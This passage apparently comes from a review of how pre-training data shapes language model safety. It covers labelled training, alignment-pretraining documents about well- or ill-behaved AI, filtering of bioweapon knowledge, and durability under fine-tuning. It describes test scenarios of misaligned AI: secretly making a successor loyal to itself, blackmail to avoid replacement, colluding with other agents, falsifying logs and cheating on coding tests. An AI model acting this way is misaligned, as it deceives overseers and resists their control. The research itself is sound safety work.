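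But post-training comes last, and a long run of reinforcement learning might undo whatever the earlier text taught.

### Labels for good and bad text

In an early attempt, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of the training text. They put a label in front of it to mark it as good or bad, then trained on everything with the usual next-token loss. Without labels, a model learns the mixture

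$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

With labels, the model can learn the good and bad sentences separately. To generate text, the developer supplies the "good" label and the model continues with text of that kind. The model still learns words and facts from the bad sentences, which it would not learn if the developer deleted those sentences.

The models had 124 million weights and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. On general text, labels cut the average toxicity score given by a classifier from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, but worse on a programming test. Deleting the bad text also made outputs cleaner, but in two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

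Korbak and colleagues then tried adding the feedback late, after ordinary pre-training on half or nine tenths of the data. In the task of avoiding personal details such as email addresses, using labels throughout gave a score of 0.0013 details per character. The best late methods gave 0.0018 when started halfway and 0.0023 when used only for the last tenth. The model trained with labels throughout was also harder to attack, as another language model needed ten rounds of searching for harmful prompts to make it leak as much as a late-trained model did after one. However, it saw two to ten times as much labelled text, so its advantage may come from the amount as well as the timing.

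### Documents about well-behaved AI

Labels act on the style of individual sentences. A more recent idea is to change what a model learns about AI systems. Pre-training text, from science fiction to research on AI risk, contains many accounts of AI that deceives or attacks people. A model playing an AI assistant might predict that such an assistant misbehaves, and so misbehave itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

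Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. They used Claude to write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

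For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar situation and behaves either well or badly. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads.

One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on web text after a keyword filter removed most text about AI, dropping about 9% of the pre-training documents. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, which described misbehaving AI for one model and well-behaved AI for the other. All four then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models answered with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

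| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents, and the effect lasted through post-training. They worked much better than removing text about AI.

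The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker. A model that answered at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would one that always chose the first option, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour one position. A model that chose by position on half the questions and picked the misaligned action on 40% of the rest would score 45%. The ordinary model's score may therefore reflect confusion as much as a tendency to misbehave, and the good documents may mainly have taught the model which answer to expect from an AI.

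Documents about misbehaving AI can do harm, though, and the effect depends heavily on when they are added. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra stage at the end of base-model training, the base model chose the misaligned action on 74% of matched questions, far above chance, and still did so on 43% after post-training. Yet a model trained on such documents throughout did better than the ordinary model after post-training. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour helps a model represent it clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress.

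Good documents worked well even when added late. In the same final stage, 500 million tokens of them gave a rate of 9% after post-training, the same rate as eleven times as much text spread over the whole of training. A developer could therefore add them to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

Ability fell modestly on average, but the drop varied between tests. Across seven tests, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the good documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. With the documents included throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

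Fiction about kind and reliable AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less than documents about the dangerous situations in the test questions. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the latter may have worked mainly because they resembled the questions. Ordinary training can also produce a low score on this test. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, which saw none of these documents, chose the misaligned action on only 8% of matched questions with the same prompt.

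### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a later attempt, led by Korbak, to reproduce the effect in a larger reasoning model. The researchers took a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that its effects wouldn't mix with those of the documents.

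On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the version with the good documents scored best and the one with the bad documents scored worst, as expected. But all three versions scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The researchers then used seven tests in a chat format. These included conversations from ChatGPT that tend to draw out deception, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On five of the seven, the good and bad documents led to similar results. The good documents led to better results on the blackmail test, but the bad documents did so on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being.

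Both versions matched or beat the one without documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment may help whichever way the stories end, perhaps because it makes the subject more prominent for the model. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, but the experiment didn't measure this.

In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others set programming problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version with good documents did best on tests of whether it would collude with other agents or falsify logs, but worst on a test about checking long documents.

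### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their results agree on the one kind of test they both used. Tice and colleagues measured behaviour almost entirely with multiple-choice questions, because their models were too weak for realistic agent tasks. Even the questions with no matching training documents had the same format and came from similar writing about AI safety. A model could learn from the documents that an AI in such a story makes the honest choice, without becoming less likely to cheat on a programming problem.

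Reasoning training probably also reduced the effect. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. If this training pushes all three versions towards similar behaviour, their starting points matter less. The smaller models had no such training. They also answered with a single letter, whereas the larger ones reasoned before answering.

The effect of scale is harder to judge because neither study varied the size of the model while keeping everything else the same. A larger model trained on more text might need more documents to change its predictions, and OpenAI accepts that 340 million tokens may be too few.

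Inserting the documents late seems a less likely cause, since late documents worked about as well as early ones in the smaller models. But those models never went through reinforcement learning, so spreading the documents throughout pre-training might still help their effects survive it.

The documents may also have been the wrong kind. OpenAI tried only one collection of fictional scenarios, and suggests trying other kinds of documents, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or explanations of the rules a model should follow. Kutasov and colleagues had success with ethical advice, which also suggests that content matters, although they didn't test the same advice at different stages of training.

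Leaving out safety training made the documents' effect easier to isolate, but it also meant that one of their intended uses went untested. Tice and colleagues propose the documents as a better starting point for safety training, not as a replacement for it. Testing the documents with and without safety training, on realistic agent tasks, would show whether the two work better together.

### Removing knowledge

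Developers can also control a model by withholding text from its training data, much as they filter out low-quality pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they used a public test of related but fairly harmless knowledge.

Their pipeline first searched every document for a list of technical terms. A small classifier then read each document that contained at least two of them and decided whether to remove it. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

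The filtered models, which also had 6.9 billion weights, scored at about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general tests didn't noticeably fall.

Filtering differs from post-training mainly in that the knowledge is harder to restore. Post-training tends to suppress an ability while leaving most of it in the weights, so a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can often bring it back. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards.

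Harmless fine-tuning gave a similar result. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. The same training didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, because the text contained none of it.

This protection matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't prevent further training. It isn't absolute, because someone with enough computing power for 100 training steps probably has enough for 10,000. The main obstacle is therefore finding good training text. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

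Filtering doesn't help when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because they still had the general ability to understand it. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

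Adding false information to the training data worked no better than removing true information. When the researchers mixed deliberately wrong biology documents into the last stage of training, the filtered models often scored higher on the test. They suspect that the documents gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses.

Filtering also seems to work better for keeping out facts than for preventing behaviour. A precise fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work it out. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many sources. O'Brien and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models trained on text without toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model needs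 to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

An experiment on timing supports this view. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and in some runs inserted a warning tag into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text.

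With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. With a search method that drops partial answers if the model predicts that the warning tag will come next, an early start worked best. This method depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, which a model has more time to learn if the tag is present from the beginning. The starting point also changed how much safety material each model received, but more material did not always make the models safer, so the amount can't fully explain the results.

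### What survives further fine-tuning

Users often fine-tune a finished model, and even harmless examples can weaken behaviour that post-training added. The new data don't reinforce that behaviour, so training can overwrite the weights it depends on.

Behaviour that a model learns earlier may be more durable. After Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on grade-school mathematics, the models that had received the safety material after about 20% of pre-training were the safest under ordinary sampling. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same as after post-training. But this was generally true of the different versions, so it doesn't show that the effects of early documents last longer than those of post-training. The documents also did not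 protect the models against emergent misalignment.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested durability more directly in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). They pre-trained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, post-trained them on up to 300 million tokens about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In some versions, they also mixed part or all of the music text into pre-training. They measured how well each model could still predict music text after learning chemistry.

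Mixing in music early barely changed the loss on music right after post-training, because every model had trained until it stopped improving. But after the chemistry stage, models that had seen more music early had forgotten less of it. A developer who tests a model only at the end of post-training would miss this difference.

These models had also seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another comparison in which every model saw the music text exactly once, divided in different proportions between pre-training and post-training. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the best results at first, but moving some of it into pre-training gave better results after the chemistry stage. A developer with limited valuable data may therefore do best to split it between pre-training and post-training.

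A simplified model suggests why. Suppose the network represents a feature of music text as the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$, which should equal some value $a$. With a squared-error loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} = (w_1 w_2 - a)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} = (w_1 w_2 - a)\,w_1$$

If both weights are zero, their gradients are also zero, so the feature never develops. Post-training on music then has to adapt features that the model also uses for other subjects, and later fine-tuning on chemistry overwrites them. Early exposure to music gives the model separate features for it, which the chemistry fine-tuning barely changes.

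In this theory, a small amount of early data can be enough to teach a model a feature. A feature of strength $\beta$ that appears in a fraction $\alpha$ of the pre-training text has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$, and the model learns it if this exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 20, 3% of the text is enough. Real networks aren't linear and their weights are rarely exactly zero, so the theory explains the pattern but doesn't predict how much data a large model would need.

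Early exposure helped in all four combinations of subjects that Feng and colleagues tried with the small models, including two in which post-training taught the model to follow instructions. Models with a billion weights mostly showed the same benefit. In one exception, early exposure to an older collection of instructions didn't noticeably improve how well the model retained it while learning a new subject, but the benefit did appear with a newer, more varied collection. All of these experiments measured loss, so they don't establish that a refusal or an honest habit would last in the same way. The final stage was also always supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

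The researchers couldn't change the pre-training data of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, so they looked for signs of the same effect. They fine-tuned the publicly available version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its earlier supervised training. It forgot about a quarter as much on examples that the base model already predicted well as on unfamiliar ones, even when it had predicted both equally well just before the chemistry training. This is only a correlation, since familiar examples may differ in other ways, but it fits the controlled experiments.
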